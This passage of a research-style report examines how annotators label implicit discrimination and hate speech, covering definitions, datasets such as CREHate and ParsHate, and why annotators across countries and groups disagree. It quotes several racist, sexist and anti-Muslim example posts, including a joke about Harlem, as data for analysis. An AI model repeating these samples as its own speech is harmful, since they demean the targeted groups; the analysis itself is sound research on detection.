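# Annotating implicit discrimination in online text: who the annotators are, why they disagree, and what their labels can show

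## Implicit discrimination and how a post gets a label

Implicit discrimination is text that demeans or excludes a social group by implication, without slurs, threats or open statements of hostility. *Social Bias Frames* (Sap, Gabriel and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a speaker who remarks that "we shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women". Platforms and researchers try to find such text with detectors, meaning any systems, from small classifiers to large language models, that judge whether a post is discriminatory. Developers train detectors on posts that people, called annotators, have sorted into categories, and test them on other posts labeled the same way. Annotators can point to an open insult in the text, but they have to infer an implied one from the words and whatever else they know, so two careful annotators can disagree.

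### Prejudice, discrimination and hate speech

Prejudice is a hostile or belittling attitude toward people because of the group they belong to, whereas discrimination is a way of treating them. As a first approximation, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Discrimination* defines discrimination as acts, practices or policies that put people at a relative disadvantage because of their membership in a salient social group. Prejudice and discrimination often go together, as when a bar in a Romanian town refused to serve several Roma men and an employee pointed them to a sign announcing the policy. But a hiring rule can disadvantage women even if nobody behind it is biased against them or careless about them (lawyers call this indirect discrimination), and a prejudiced person may never get the chance to disadvantage anyone.

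Neutral wording can also be used to discriminate. In the Jim Crow era, southern US states set literacy tests for voters that did not mention race but were meant to keep African Americans from voting. Implicit discrimination in a post works similarly, but an annotator sees only the wording and has to guess the purpose. Whether the label can support any conclusion about the writer's attitude is a question of validity, the degree to which a label measures what it is said to measure.

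Laws, platforms and datasets define hate speech differently. The Council of the European Union's *Council Framework Decision 2008/913/JHA* (2008) obliges member states to punish public incitement to violence or hatred against groups defined by race, colour, religion, descent, or national or ethnic origin. The remark about hiring standards falls outside that description because it incites nobody, and also because the list does not include sex. The working definition in the United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* is much broader. It covers any pejorative or discriminatory language about people on the basis of who they are, including their gender, so the remark could well qualify. The United Nations adds that international human rights law has no universal definition of hate speech.

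Platform rules change as well. Meta's *Hateful conduct*, the rule for Facebook and Instagram, covers direct attacks on people, rather than on concepts or institutions, based on protected characteristics such as race, religion, disability and sex. Meta relaxed the rule in January 2025 (The Intercept, 2025). The older text, still visible in the change log, gave "I believe that males are superior to females" as an example of a forbidden statement, but the current text has no such example. An annotator using the old rule and one using the new could correctly give that sentence opposite labels.

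Dataset makers often borrow their definition of hate speech. Korre, Muti and colleagues (2024), in *Untangling Hate Speech Definitions*, collected 493 definitions from laws, platforms, dictionaries, Wikipedia and research papers, and found that 17 of 30 research papers had borrowed theirs. Borrowed definitions do not always match local law. For example, one dataset of Levantine Arabic tweets uses an American definition that includes gender and sexual orientation, but the laws that Korre and colleagues found for Syria, Jordan and Israel, where people speak this dialect, mention neither.

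### Working out what is implied

Listeners have to infer that the speaker of the hiring remark ranks women below men, because the speaker never says so. The speaker warns against lowering standards. That warning makes sense only if hiring more women would require lower standards, so the speaker must think that women candidates are less qualified. Most adults can make this inference with only a general sense of why people say things.

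Another example from Sap and colleagues, in which someone calls an all-Muslim movie a "box office bomb", requires more of the listener. The phrase literally refers to poor ticket sales, and only a listener who knows the stereotype linking Muslims with terrorism will hear the pun. That listener may also be wrong to hear a pun if the film simply flopped.

The third case is a tweet from *Latent Hatred*, a dataset by ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues (2021): "Horrors... Disney will be forced into hiring Americans". The reader first has to recognize the sarcasm. ElSherief and colleagues then interpret the tweet as a complaint that Disney hires only non-citizens, or really only non-white people. They base this reading on the hate group in whose context the tweet appeared. A reader who saw the tweet alone could reasonably take it as a grumble about work visas.

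In all three examples the speaker states one thing and implies another. *ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026), a dataset of Reddit threads in six languages, distinguishes this from a milder degree of implicitness, in which someone plainly asserts something harmful but uses no toxic words. Datasets tend to label both "implicit". For instance, one of the implicit examples in *Latent Hatred* plainly demands an end to all non-white immigration. It contains no slur, but readers have very little to infer. So a detector can do well on an "implicit" category partly by recognising posts that state their harmful meaning openly without using toxic words.

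### Two schemes for labelling the implied part

For most early datasets, annotators judged only whether a post was toxic, so the labels don't record what they thought the post meant. Sap and colleagues instead asked whether anyone could find the post offensive, whether its author intended to offend, and whether it was lewd. An annotator who saw possible offence then indicated whether the post targeted a group or only an individual. If it targeted a group, the annotator named the group and wrote out the implied stereotypes in a simple fixed form, such as "women are less qualified". Finally, annotators judged whether the post's author might belong to the group, since people hear a slur or a self-deprecating joke differently when it comes from a member.

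Because annotators answer separate questions about each post, the dataset records that a joke about being unable to pronounce Korean names is offensive, that its author did not mean to offend, and that it implies Koreans have weird names. A single toxic-or-not label would have lost most of this information. The dataset contains 44,671 posts and about 34,000 distinct pairs of a group and an implied statement.

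*Latent Hatred* treats implicit discrimination as a less overt form of hate speech. ElSherief and colleagues count a post as implicit hate if it disparages people for their race, gender or another protected characteristic in coded or indirect language. In the first stage of annotation, workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk read Twitter's definition of hate speech and some examples, passed a short test, and sorted about 19,100 tweets. By majority vote, they labelled 933 tweets explicit hate, 4,909 implicit hate and 13,291 not hate.

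The second stage sorted the implicit tweets into six types:

- white grievance, which casts the majority as the real victims of racism
- incitement, which includes praise for hate groups and their ideologies as well as displays of ingroup power
- inferiority language
- irony
- stereotypes and misinformation
- threats and intimidation, including threats to people's rights

This was too fine for the crowd workers, whose agreement in trial batches stayed below 30 per cent. ElSherief and colleagues therefore hired three research assistants and trained them over seven pilot batches. The assistants could also answer "not hate", which removed about 15 per cent of the tweets that the crowd majority had called implicit hate. Trained and untrained readers evidently disagreed about whether some tweets were hateful at all.

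A positive label means something different in each dataset. *Social Bias Frames* labels a post positive if it could offend anyone, which is a low threshold, while *Latent Hatred* uses a platform's definition of hate speech.

### From a pile of posts to a benchmark

Other datasets follow roughly the same steps. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers for *Data Annotation as Measurement*. They stress that many choices along the way go undocumented because teams treat them as defaults. In *Web(er) of Hate*, Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025) counted what dataset makers report across 135 datasets of hate speech and related abuse in 36 languages.

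The first step is collecting posts, and what "implicit" looks like in a dataset depends a good deal on where its makers looked. Hateful posts are rare in a random sample, so makers search for them, and 73 of the 135 datasets used keyword searches, which find slurs well but often miss insinuation. ElSherief and colleagues instead gathered tweets from the most-followed accounts of US hate groups and removed those with openly offensive words. *Social Bias Frames* drew heavily on forums for offensive jokes, so 31 per cent of its posts are questions that set up a mean joke, by the count of ElSherief and colleagues.

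A post's label also depends on the guidelines. Wang and colleagues found that 23 datasets report no definition of what they label, 71 adopt an earlier one and 41 state their own. Guidelines can ask annotators for their own judgement (descriptive annotation) or ask them to apply a given rule uniformly (prescriptive annotation). They can also lack the detail needed to label implicit posts. *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations* (2026) lists four guiding principles, which deal with demeaning or dehumanising language, explicit statements of hate, slurs, and merely accusing another person of being hateful. These would give an annotator little help with the hiring remark. The length of the passage being labelled also affects the result. Harvey and colleagues interviewed someone whose team had coded trial transcripts for gender stereotypes and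 chose longer passages because this raised agreement. As a result, a sexual insinuation repeated three times in an exchange counted only once.

Then the team recruits annotators. Some are crowd workers, and others are students or experts whom the researchers pick by hand. Of the 135 datasets, 78 do not report annotator demographics. *Social Bias Frames* reports that its annotators all worked from the United States or Canada and that 82 per cent of them were White. In *Joint Detection*, three women students aged 20 to 24 labelled one batch of the Danish tweets.

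Each post usually gets several labels, often three, but 13 datasets relied on one annotator per post at some stage. *Latent Hatred* did so for its six types. Once the research assistants had reached moderate agreement, each labelled a separate share of the tweets, with one further agreement check halfway through.

The team then combines the labels into a single gold label, which serves as the dataset's correct answer for that post. The most common method is the majority vote, which picks the label that most of the post's annotators chose. Wang and colleagues found that 48 datasets used a simple majority. For another 27, the teams brought in annotators from outside the original pool. In *Cracking the Code* (2025), for example, a fourth student settled disputes over how Chinese posts encode hate (by pun, metaphor, irony and so on). For eight datasets, the teams held meetings to resolve disagreements,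 and for nine they discarded the disputed posts.

Wang and colleagues point out that discarding posts that annotators disagree on removes the difficult and ambiguous cases. This probably affects implicit posts most. In *ParsHate* (2026), three native Persian speakers labelled 10,000 tweets. Their chance-corrected agreement (agreement beyond what their overall label frequencies would produce by chance) was 0.69 on whether a tweet was hateful and 0.51 on the implicit-hate label.

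Majority voting keeps disputed posts in the dataset, but the gold label doesn't record the disagreement. In the first stage of *Latent Hatred*, at least two of the three workers agreed on 95.3 per cent of tweets, but all three agreed on only 45.6 per cent. For about half of the tweets, then, one worker chose a different label from the other two. The test labels in *Social Bias Frames* also omit annotators' uncertainty. Sap and colleagues converted every "maybe" to a "yes" before combining the answers, so a post that two annotators found possibly offensive and the third found harmless was labelled offensive.

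Finally, the team publishes the result as a benchmark, a fixed set of posts and labels that researchers use to score and compare detectors. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), a study of the risks of using language models as annotators, uses the *Latent Hatred* labels, including those decided by crowd vote, as its ground truth. If a detector agrees with the one worker who dissented on a tweet, the benchmark counts its answer as wrong.

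### Why annotators disagree

Researchers have drawn up several lists of the causes of disagreement, under varying names. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023) sorts them into differences between raters, problems in the text, unclear task descriptions and randomness. For implicit posts, five causes matter most. An annotator may be tired or skimming for keywords, and pick a label they would correct on a second look. An annotator may lack relevant knowledge, such as the stereotype behind a pun or the identity of the person using a reclaimed slur (an example from *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!*, 2026). Annotators may differ in strictness, meaning how readily they label posts "discriminatory" in general. They may read the same rule differently where the guidelines leave a gap. And the text itself may support both an innocent reading and a demeaning one.

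It is hard to tell from the labels how much each cause contributes, because a two-to-one split looks the same whatever produced it. Schouten and colleagues investigated this by having annotators review and classify their disagreements on 47 English comments. The annotators had written down the implication they saw in each comment before answering questions about it. They had originally given identical answers for 34 to 82 per cent of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected slips and set aside cases where different answers were both true, the figure was at least 72 per cent on every question. Most of the remaining disagreements came from different interpretations that the annotators accepted as valid. The sample is small and contains only comments that all the annotators already agreed had a toxic implication, so it leaves out disagreements about whether a comment had one.

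The remedy for disagreement depends on its cause. Retraining helps with careless work, and better instructions help with an unclear rule, but neither adds information that a post lacks. Harvey and colleagues cite research on annotation managers who treated all low agreement as annotator error, rejected the work of many annotators and refused to pay for it.

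## Local knowledge and country of residence

Some posts make full sense only to people who know a particular country. One Persian tweet in *ParsHate* tells an unnamed group to stop talking about religion, now that they hug Chávez's mother. The tweet alludes to the funeral of the Venezuelan president Hugo Chávez, where Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, then president of Iran, embraced Chávez's mother and caused a religious controversy at home. Annotators who remember this read the tweet as an attack on a political camp, while others read it as a vague complaint. Even annotators who agree on what counts as hateful may therefore judge the tweet differently.

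### Missing knowledge and differing norms

Annotators may need to know local customs as well as events. In another tweet in *ParsHate*, a user asks Iran's clerics what colour of rope they prefer. The words sound like a polite question unless the annotator knows that offering someone a rope is a way of calling for their hanging.

A shared language doesn't remove the problem. For the CREHate dataset, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, had people in five English-speaking countries label the same posts. One post is a joke: "Why did they plant trees in harlem? For free public transit." To understand it, a reader has to know that Harlem is a historically Black part of New York, and also know the racist comparison of Black people to monkeys. Most annotators in Australia, Britain, Singapore and the United States labelled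 the joke hateful, but most in South Africa did not. Another post, from South Africa, denounces the EFF (the Economic Freedom Fighters, a political party) as a terrorist organisation. Foreign annotators who have never heard of the party can't easily tell whether the writer is attacking its politics or its voters.

A post with a slur normally counts as explicit, but some slurs are local, and people elsewhere may not recognise them. One Australian post uses a slur for Aboriginal people. The Australian, British and South African majorities labelled it hateful, and the American and Singaporean majorities did not, perhaps because they didn't know the word. Unfamiliarity with a slur doesn't always have this effect. Another post sneers at "a pikey" (a mostly British slur for Travellers) for calling someone else uneducated, and every majority except the Australian one labelled it hateful. The American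 and Singaporean annotators may have done so because the sentence makes it fairly obvious that the word is an insult.

Annotators may also understand a message in the same way but disagree about whether it is acceptable, because their norms differ. A post from Singapore complains that Malays have a "holier than thou" attitude and calls this sickening. Most Australian and British annotators labelled it hateful, but most Singaporean annotators did not. The Singaporeans are unlikely to have missed the hostility through lack of local knowledge, since they live alongside Malays. It seems more likely that they saw an everyday complaint where the others saw a generalisation about an ethnic group, although nobody asked them.

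Some differences in norms are written into law. *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) provides test sentences for hate speech detectors in Southeast Asian languages and defines hate speech as abuse aimed at members of a protected group. Two local experts per country consulted national legislation and then proposed which groups to protect. Only Thailand's list includes vulnerable workers. Only the lists for the Philippines and Vietnam include people living with HIV, so a sentence demeaning them does not count as hate speech under the lists for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand.

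Annotators who missed a reference will often change their label once someone explains it. Explanation doesn't resolve disagreements that come from different norms, so whoever builds the dataset has to decide whose norms the gold label should follow. Majority voting handles both kinds of disagreement badly. For example, if only one of three annotators catches an allusion, the two who missed it outvote the one who understood the post.

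A lack of local knowledge can also be hard to distinguish from a difference in norms. How offensive a swear word feels depends on where and how a person has heard it used, and Lee and colleagues suggest that this is one reason annotators from different countries disagree about posts with swearing. If an annotator has heard a word only in films, it is not obvious which of the two explains their label.

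### Explaining the terms to annotators

If missing knowledge causes the disagreement, supplying it should increase agreement. Researchers tested this with annotators from the groups that the hate speech targeted and annotators from outside those groups. They measured agreement between the two sets of annotators before and after adding background on the meaning of hate terms that general annotators were unlikely to know. Agreement rose by up to 11.3 per cent on average, and the outsiders' labels moved toward those of the targeted groups.

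This is the most direct evidence for the knowledge explanation. If the outsiders had already understood the terms and were just more tolerant of them, a note on vocabulary should have made little difference. But annotators who are told that a word is a term of hate can also guess which label the researchers expect, so some of the gain may come from that guess. The method also works best when there is a term to explain, and the tweet about Chávez's mother contains no unusual word for a glossary to define.

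Its makers sorted the implicit hate in *ParsHate* by how it worked, which allows another comparison between the two explanations:

| How the tweet implies hate | Share of implicit-hate tweets | Cases with disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural or historical reference | 48% | 38% |
| Sarcasm or figurative language | 36% | 27% |
| Other indirect strategies | 16% | 22% |

The first two rows involve different kinds of disagreement. Annotators disagreed over references mainly because some recognised a political or historical allusion and others didn't. With sarcasm, they disagreed about whether a figurative remark was hateful or merely critical, which is closer to a difference in norms. So missing knowledge produced the most disagreement here, but differing norms clearly contributed too.

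These percentages are based on small numbers. About 3,100 of the 10,000 tweets are hateful and only 7 per cent of those are implicit, which leaves roughly 100 cultural references, about 40 of them disputed. More than three quarters of the hateful tweets attack political targets, so many of them are not discrimination against a social group in the usual sense. The 38 per cent could also be too low, because if only one annotator caught an allusion, the other two may have outvoted that annotator and kept the tweet out of the implicit-hate category.

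### The same posts in five countries

CREHate is the most detailed comparison of how countries label the same English posts. It covers hate speech in general, so many of its posts are explicit. Lee and colleagues took 980 of its 1,580 posts from *Social Bias Frames*, whose material is mostly American, and balanced them across the targeted groups. To find the other 600, they asked people in Australia, Britain, Singapore and South Africa which groups were common targets of hate in their country and what words people used for them. They searched Reddit and the YouTube channels of local news sites for those words and kept 150 posts per country.

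Lee and colleagues recruited 1,061 annotators from the four countries and the United States. Each was a citizen and resident of their country and had spent most of their life there. All first read the United Nations definition of hate speech and the same set of examples, so annotators in every country were at least nominally applying the same rule. They could answer "hate", "non-hate" or "I don't know". Lee and colleagues collected five definite answers per post from each country, 39,500 in all, and used the majority vote within each country as that country's label.

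All five countries gave the same label to only 56.2 per cent of the posts. One country's label differed from the other four on another 25.5 per cent, and the remaining 18 per cent or so split three to two. Pairs of countries agreed on 78.8 per cent of posts on average, ranging from 74.0 per cent for Singapore and South Africa to 83.7 per cent for Australia and Britain. A detector's score on CREHate therefore depends on which country's labels count as correct.

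Any two groups of five people will disagree about some posts, even if they all live in the same place, so the 56.2 per cent may not reflect cultural difference alone. To estimate how much of this disagreement to expect, Lee and colleagues pooled the 25 labels for each post, drew two groups of five at random, took each group's majority vote and checked whether the two votes matched. They ran this procedure on the whole dataset 100,000 times. The random groups agreed on 81 per cent of posts on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points across repetitions.

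Annotators in Singapore and South Africa agreed with each other much less than randomly mixed groups did, by more than eight standard deviations. Agreement between annotators in Britain and Singapore was five standard deviations below that baseline, while agreement between those in Australia and Britain was about three above it. Differences this large are very unlikely to come from individual variation alone.

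Most of the disagreement between countries in CREHate would have appeared between any two small groups of these annotators. Random groups disagreed about 19 per cent of posts and national groups disagreed about 21 per cent, so being from different countries added about two percentage points on average. It added seven for the most distant pair.

Some evidence suggests that the extra disagreement is related to cultural differences. Lee and colleagues compared label agreement between pairs of countries with an index of how far apart their cultural norms are, and found that more distant pairs tended to agree less (correlation -0.66). But there were only ten pairs, and each country appears in four of them, so one unusual country could produce much of the pattern.

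Singapore may be that country, for reasons that have little to do with culture. Lee and colleagues recruited the Australian, British and South African annotators on the crowdsourcing site Prolific, the Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk and the Singaporeans on a third site, Tictag. Platform can't explain all the differences between countries, because the South Africans were not especially close to the Australians and British, who also came from Prolific, while the Americans and British came from different sites and were the second-closest pair. But only Singaporeans used Tictag, so the effect of living in Singapore can't be separated from the effect of being a Tictag worker.

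Annotators also disagreed with others from their own country, which complicates comparisons between countries. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement corrected for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.46 for the American annotators, 0.43 for the British, 0.41 for the Australians, 0.35 for the South Africans and 0.34 for the Singaporeans. When five people are closely divided, replacing one of them can flip the majority. The lower agreement within Singapore and South Africa should therefore make their labels match other countries' labels less often, even if typical opinion there were no different, and these two countries had the lowest agreement of any pair. Comparing two separate panels from Singapore would be a good check, but CREHate has only five labels per post from each country, which is too few.

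The national samples may also differ in ways other than nationality. Lee and colleagues balanced the annotators by gender but not by education or race, and found that labelling differed significantly by all three. If one country's annotators were better educated than another's, some of the effect of education would show up as an effect of country.

### What the countries disagreed about

If unfamiliar references cause disagreement, countries should disagree more about the posts that Lee and colleagues collected for their local content than about the mostly American posts from *Social Bias Frames*. They do, but only modestly. Pairs of countries agreed on 76.2 per cent of the local posts and 80.5 per cent of the *Social Bias Frames* posts. The gap is larger for the posts that countries labelled hateful. On an overlap score where 1 means that two countries labelled exactly the same posts hateful,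 the average was 0.68 for the local posts and 0.80 for the *Social Bias Frames* posts.

Local references are one possible reason. Another is that many of the local posts are comments under news videos, where people argue about divisive issues, and annotators in any country might disagree about such comments.

Two of the researchers coded the likely reason for disagreement in 400 of the 692 posts on which the countries' labels differed. They attributed 44.3 per cent of the disagreement to ambiguity in the text, 37.5 per cent to subjectivity, and the rest, about 18 per cent, to missing information and careless annotation. Among the narrower reasons, sarcasm was the most common, followed by "personal bias" (annotators' own opinions on a divisive topic), swearing and incomplete information.

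An example of incomplete information is a Singaporean comment that asks whether, "with the repeal of 377A", married men will now go to church to have gay sex. Section 377A was the Singaporean law against sex between men, and a reader who doesn't know this has little basis for judging the comment. An Australian comment accuses an Irish person of supporting IRA murderers. The researchers categorized it under personal bias instead, because annotators' views of the conflict could affect how they judge it.

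Missing knowledge may be more than the minor cause it appears to be in these results, because the incomplete-information category is probably a lower bound on how often it mattered. The coders worked from the posts and didn't ask annotators what they had understood. A post coded as sarcasm could have divided the countries because some annotators missed the sarcasm, or because everyone noticed it and only some minded. Lee and colleagues point out that sarcasm about a specific culture may be hard for outsiders to identify. The coding also required judgement. Working separately, the coders reached a chance-corrected agreement of 0.56 before they discussed the posts and settled on a single reason for each. Incomplete information did come up more often for the local posts than for those from *Social Bias Frames*, as we would expect if missing knowledge caused some of the disagreement.

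### Regions, moral values and admitting confusion

In *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) asked a similar question on a larger scale, with 4,309 participants from 21 countries. They grouped the countries into eight regions: North America, Latin America, Western Europe, Sub-Saharan Africa, Oceania, the Arab world, an Indian cultural sphere and a Chinese one (the "Sinosphere"). Each participant rated 40 of 4,554 English comments on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive", and every comment received at least three ratings per region. Half of the participants saw a definition of extremely offensive language, and the other half used their own. All reported a high level of English.

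Davani and colleagues chose half of the comments because earlier annotators had disagreed about them, and another 40 per cent because they mention a religion, gender or sexual orientation, so the sample is not random. Annotators from different regions disagreed most about comments that mention such groups.

One comment complains about transgender athletes and students and adds, "This is what feminism gets you in society." Raters from North America, Latin America, Oceania and the Arab region judged it offensive on balance, while those from Western Europe, Sub-Saharan Africa, the Indian sphere and the Sinosphere did not. The comment contains no local allusion, so a fluent reader anywhere should be able to see what the writer is unhappy about. A difference in norms is therefore a more natural explanation for the split than a difference in local knowledge. But the split doesn't follow any simple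 division between liberal and conservative societies, and with as few as three raters per region, some of it may be chance.

Davani and colleagues tested whether regions have shared perspectives by dividing the agreement among people in a region by their agreement with people elsewhere. A ratio above 1 means that people agree more with others in their region than with outsiders. The ratio was highest in Sub-Saharan Africa (1.36), North America (1.31) and Western Europe (1.22), and all three results remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The Sinosphere's ratio was 1.00, so its members agreed with outsiders as much as with one another.

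The agreement scores behind these ratios are very low. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, they ranged from 0.09 to 0.14 within regions and from 0.09 to 0.11 across regions. The choice of divisive comments must have lowered all these scores. Still, like the results for the random groups in CREHate, they indicate that where people live has a measurable effect on their labels, but that people who live in the same place still differ a great deal.

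Participants also responded to 36 statements about moral values, covering care, equality, proportionality (people getting what they deserve), authority, loyalty and purity. Davani and colleagues used the answers to sort everyone into six clusters, regardless of where they lived. One cluster had a higher ratio (1.46) than any region. In another, made up of the people who agreed least with the moral statements, the ratio was 0.75, so its members agreed with outsiders more than with each other. Grouping annotators by values can evidently produce more cohesive groups than grouping them by region, but it doesn't do so reliably. Values and region also overlap. The cluster that endorsed all six values most strongly, for example, came mostly from the Indian sphere, Sub-Saharan Africa and the Arab region.

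Participants could also answer "I do not understand this message", but the results suggest that this option did not directly measure missing knowledge. People in North America, Western Europe and Oceania chose it for about 6 per cent of comments, while people in the Sinosphere and Sub-Saharan Africa chose it for about 2 per cent. Women chose it more often than men, and people aged 50 or over chose it more often than younger people.

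Davani and colleagues suggest that the English comments may explain the regional differences, but one would expect English comments to confuse people in China more than people in Canada. Perhaps the option measures how willing people are to admit confusion. It also doesn't capture the most troublesome cases, because an annotator who misses an allusion usually thinks they understood the post. Someone who takes the Harlem joke for a silly remark about trees, for example, has no reason to choose the option.

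Both projects left these answers out of their main results. Davani and colleagues removed them before comparing the regions, and the CREHate labels are based only on "hate" and "non-hate" answers, although 3 to 7 per cent of the raw answers were "I don't know".

### Differences within a country

Recruiting local annotators helps with local references, but even long-term residents may not recognise all of them. The three annotators for *ParsHate* were all women aged 25 to 35 with graduate degrees who had lived in Iran for more than twenty years. Despite their similar backgrounds, they didn't all recognise the same political and historical allusions.

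In *GENDIS*, a larger example, Koch, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) collected 9,600 YouTube comments, 3,200 each from popular channels in India, Kenya and Nigeria, and recruited three nationals of each country to label its comments. Annotators first decided whether a comment referred to gender and, if it did, whether it treated gender negatively, positively or neutrally. They were not asked to find hate speech. The guidelines required them to rely on cultural interpretation where necessary and to count a comment as gender-related if the local context implied it.

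Agreement on the combined label (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.77 in India and 0.72 in Kenya but only 0.47 in Nigeria. In 362 comments across the three countries, most annotators saw a reference to gender but no two of them agreed on its tone, and 306 of those comments were Nigerian. Many of these disagreements were over short, culturally specific phrases, such as *nwanyi oma* (Igbo for "good woman") or "man must hustle". Three annotators who all know a phrase well could still read it differently, one as a plain description, another as a compliment and the third as a stereotype about how men ought to behave.

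Language may have contributed to the disagreement in Nigeria. The three annotators there reported speaking English, Hausa and Yoruba, but about 7 per cent of the Nigerian comments contain Igbo and 18 per cent contain Nigerian Pidgin. The annotators could use translation tools, but these tend to handle slang and mixed languages poorly. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from gaps in knowledge between language communities within the country, similar to those between countries.

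The figure of 306 also overstates the disagreement about tone. Annotators judged a comment's tone only if they thought it referred to gender. If one of the three thought it did not, the comment had no majority on tone whenever the other two disagreed. The Nigerian annotators disagreed more about whether comments referred to gender, so they were bound to leave more comments without a majority on tone.

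High agreement can also mislead. Three native speakers per language checked the sentences in SEAHateCheck, and their chance-corrected agreement was 0.85, far above anything in CREHate. But Ng and colleagues had created these sentences by filling in translated templates that they designed to be clearly hateful or clearly harmless. They kept only the sentences on which all three annotators agreed and dropped any that an annotator flagged as unnatural or as needing more context, which removed more than a tenth of the sentences. That is sensible for a test with clear right answers, but agreement on such sentences can't show that Indonesians, for example, mostly agree about the posts they see online.

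Three annotators are also too few to represent a country. Koch and colleagues recruited theirs through professional networks, and caution that they may not represent national opinion and that another well-informed panel could reasonably have labelled the comments differently. In CREHate, more than a thousand people shared the work, so each person's habits affected only a few posts. In GENDIS, the same three people labelled all 3,200 comments from their country. If one Nigerian annotator was unusually quick to see a stereotype, that alone could have lowered Nigeria's agreement.

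## Whether the annotator belongs to the targeted group

Ingroup annotators, or insiders, belong to the group that a post is about, and outgroup annotators, or outsiders, do not. Insiders notice some things that outsiders miss, but they also disagree a good deal with one another, and in one large comparison the outsiders usually saw more harm than the insiders did. These findings only partly support what researchers often assume, that the targets of a prejudice recognise it better than other people do. If that assumption is right, dataset makers should recruit insiders and side with them when the two groups disagree.

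### Familiarity and personal stake

Annotators from the targeted group could be better at recognising prejudice because they are more familiar with the stereotypes, having heard them at school or at work. They may also read more carefully, or give writers less benefit of the doubt, because a hostile post that goes unnoticed can hurt them or their families.

Careful reading and suspicion affect labels differently. Merritt (2026), in *A missed opportunity*, recommends separating them with signal detection theory, a framework for studying decisions under uncertainty. Researchers can use it to measure how accurately people tell prejudiced events from unprejudiced ones and, separately, their general tendency to call ambiguous events prejudiced. This tendency is close to what annotation researchers would call strictness.

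Suppose 100 posts in a set of 200 are prejudiced. One annotator flags 80 of those and 20 of the harmless ones, while another flags 90 of the prejudiced posts and 34 of the harmless ones. The second annotator catches more prejudice because they flag posts more readily, but the two are about equally accurate. The usual measure of accuracy, d′, converts each rate to a z-score (its position on a standard normal curve) and subtracts the score for false alarms from the score for correct detections. This gives 0.84 − (−0.84) = 1.68 for the first annotator and 1.28 − (−0.41) = 1.69 for the second.

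Familiarity should mainly make annotators more accurate, while a personal stake could make them more accurate, stricter or both. *Algorithmic Fairness in NLP* (2025) predicts that vigilant insiders will wrongly flag ambiguous posts more often and that outsiders will miss subtle hate speech more often, but it tests this on language models playing members of each group. Merritt knows of no study that has applied signal detection methods to how people judge ambiguous incidents.

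One obstacle is that the calculation requires an independent list of which ambiguous posts are really prejudiced, and nobody has one. If a team uses the insiders' labels instead, the insiders are right by definition.

Psychologists have tested familiarity more directly by asking about history. In *The Marley Hypothesis*, Nelson, Adams and Salter had Black and White American students judge whether statements about past racism were true. The Association for Psychological Science's *Claims of "Post-Racial" Society and Other Denials of Racism May Reflect Ignorance of History* reports that 199 European American and 74 African American students took part, and that the false statements described plausible but invented incidents. The White students were worse at telling true statements from false ones and perceived less present-day racism, and the difference in knowledge helped to explain the difference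 in perception. The groups also differed more in their perception of systemic racism when their racial identity mattered more to them, which fits the idea of a personal stake.

Bonam, Nair Das and colleagues (2019), in *Ignoring history, denying racism*, found a similar pattern among students at one racially diverse university. In their second study, people who were taught about the history of US housing policy then acknowledged more systemic racism than a control group did. But *Ignorance of History and Perceptions of Racism* reports two replications, in a different region and institution, that found no significant difference in knowledge between Black and White participants. Knowledge also varies within a racial group. In a study described by PsyPost (2022) in *Ignorance of history may partly explain why Republicans perceive less racism than Democrats*, White Republicans knew less about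 historical racism than White Democrats did.

All these studies concern racism in society or in described incidents, so they are only indirect evidence about labelling posts. Insiders and outsiders may also disagree because they define racism differently, which has little to do with what they know or have at stake. *Group-based Differences in Perceptions of Racism* (Carter and Murphy, 2015) reviews evidence that Black and White Americans differ on which attitudes and behaviours count as racism.

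### What non-Black participants missed

In *Linguistically Differentiating Acts and Recalls of Racial Microaggressions on Social Media*, Gunturi, Kumar and colleagues (2024) asked people to explain their labels, which helps show why annotators inside and outside the targeted group disagree. Racial microaggressions are subtle acts of racism that often leave their targets unsure what the speaker intended. The researchers collected 2,000 posts that were themselves microaggressions against Black people and 1,264 in which someone recalls experiencing one, mostly from Reddit.

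Six Black and nine non-Black participants, all aged 19 to 26, attended separate 90-minute workshops. In each workshop, the researchers went through examples, and the group labelled 20 posts together and discussed them. Participants then labelled about 300 posts at home.

Some of the disagreements arose because not all participants knew the stereotypes. Non-Black participants saw nothing wrong with questions about whether Black people find it hard to swim or why they like watermelon, while the Black participants recognised the stereotypes immediately. Annotators outside the United States had the same problem with the Harlem joke.

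In other cases the non-Black participants understood the words perfectly well but judged them differently:

- One post asks why Black people are so good at sports and suggests that they "must be naturally athletic". Two non-Black participants took this as praise. The Black participants objected that it credits athletes' bodies and ignores their work.
- Another post attributes 90 per cent of "violent outbreaks" to Black people. Three non-Black participants read it as a statistic. A Black participant replied that such figures partly reflect whom the police chose to monitor.
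- A third writer doesn't care whether people are "black, gay, green, alien, or inanimate objects". Several non-Black participants saw an endorsement of equality, but Black participants saw a refusal to acknowledge that race affects people's lives.

Black participants also treated phrases like "I don't mean to be racist" as a warning sign, where non-Black participants often overlooked them.

Familiarity with stereotypes explains the watermelon question well, but the post about not caring whether people are black or green involves a disagreement about what racism is. An outsider could know every stereotype about Black people and still think ignoring race is a decent ideal.

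The study is too small to establish how often outsiders miss such things. None of the nine non-Black participants was listed as White. Most were South Asian or Middle Eastern, and if some grew up outside the United States, their unfamiliarity with American stereotypes may reflect where they grew up more than their race. If all nine labelled the posts about sport and violence, most agreed with the Black participants, so a majority vote among outsiders would have produced the same label.

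Gunturi and colleagues also decided in advance that Black participants' labels would settle disagreements, and they describe other participants' differing labels as errors. That is a reasonable choice for a dataset about what Black people experience as racism. Under this rule, though, the study could record harm that other participants missed but could not count cases where Black participants saw harm that wasn't there.

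### When outsiders see more harm

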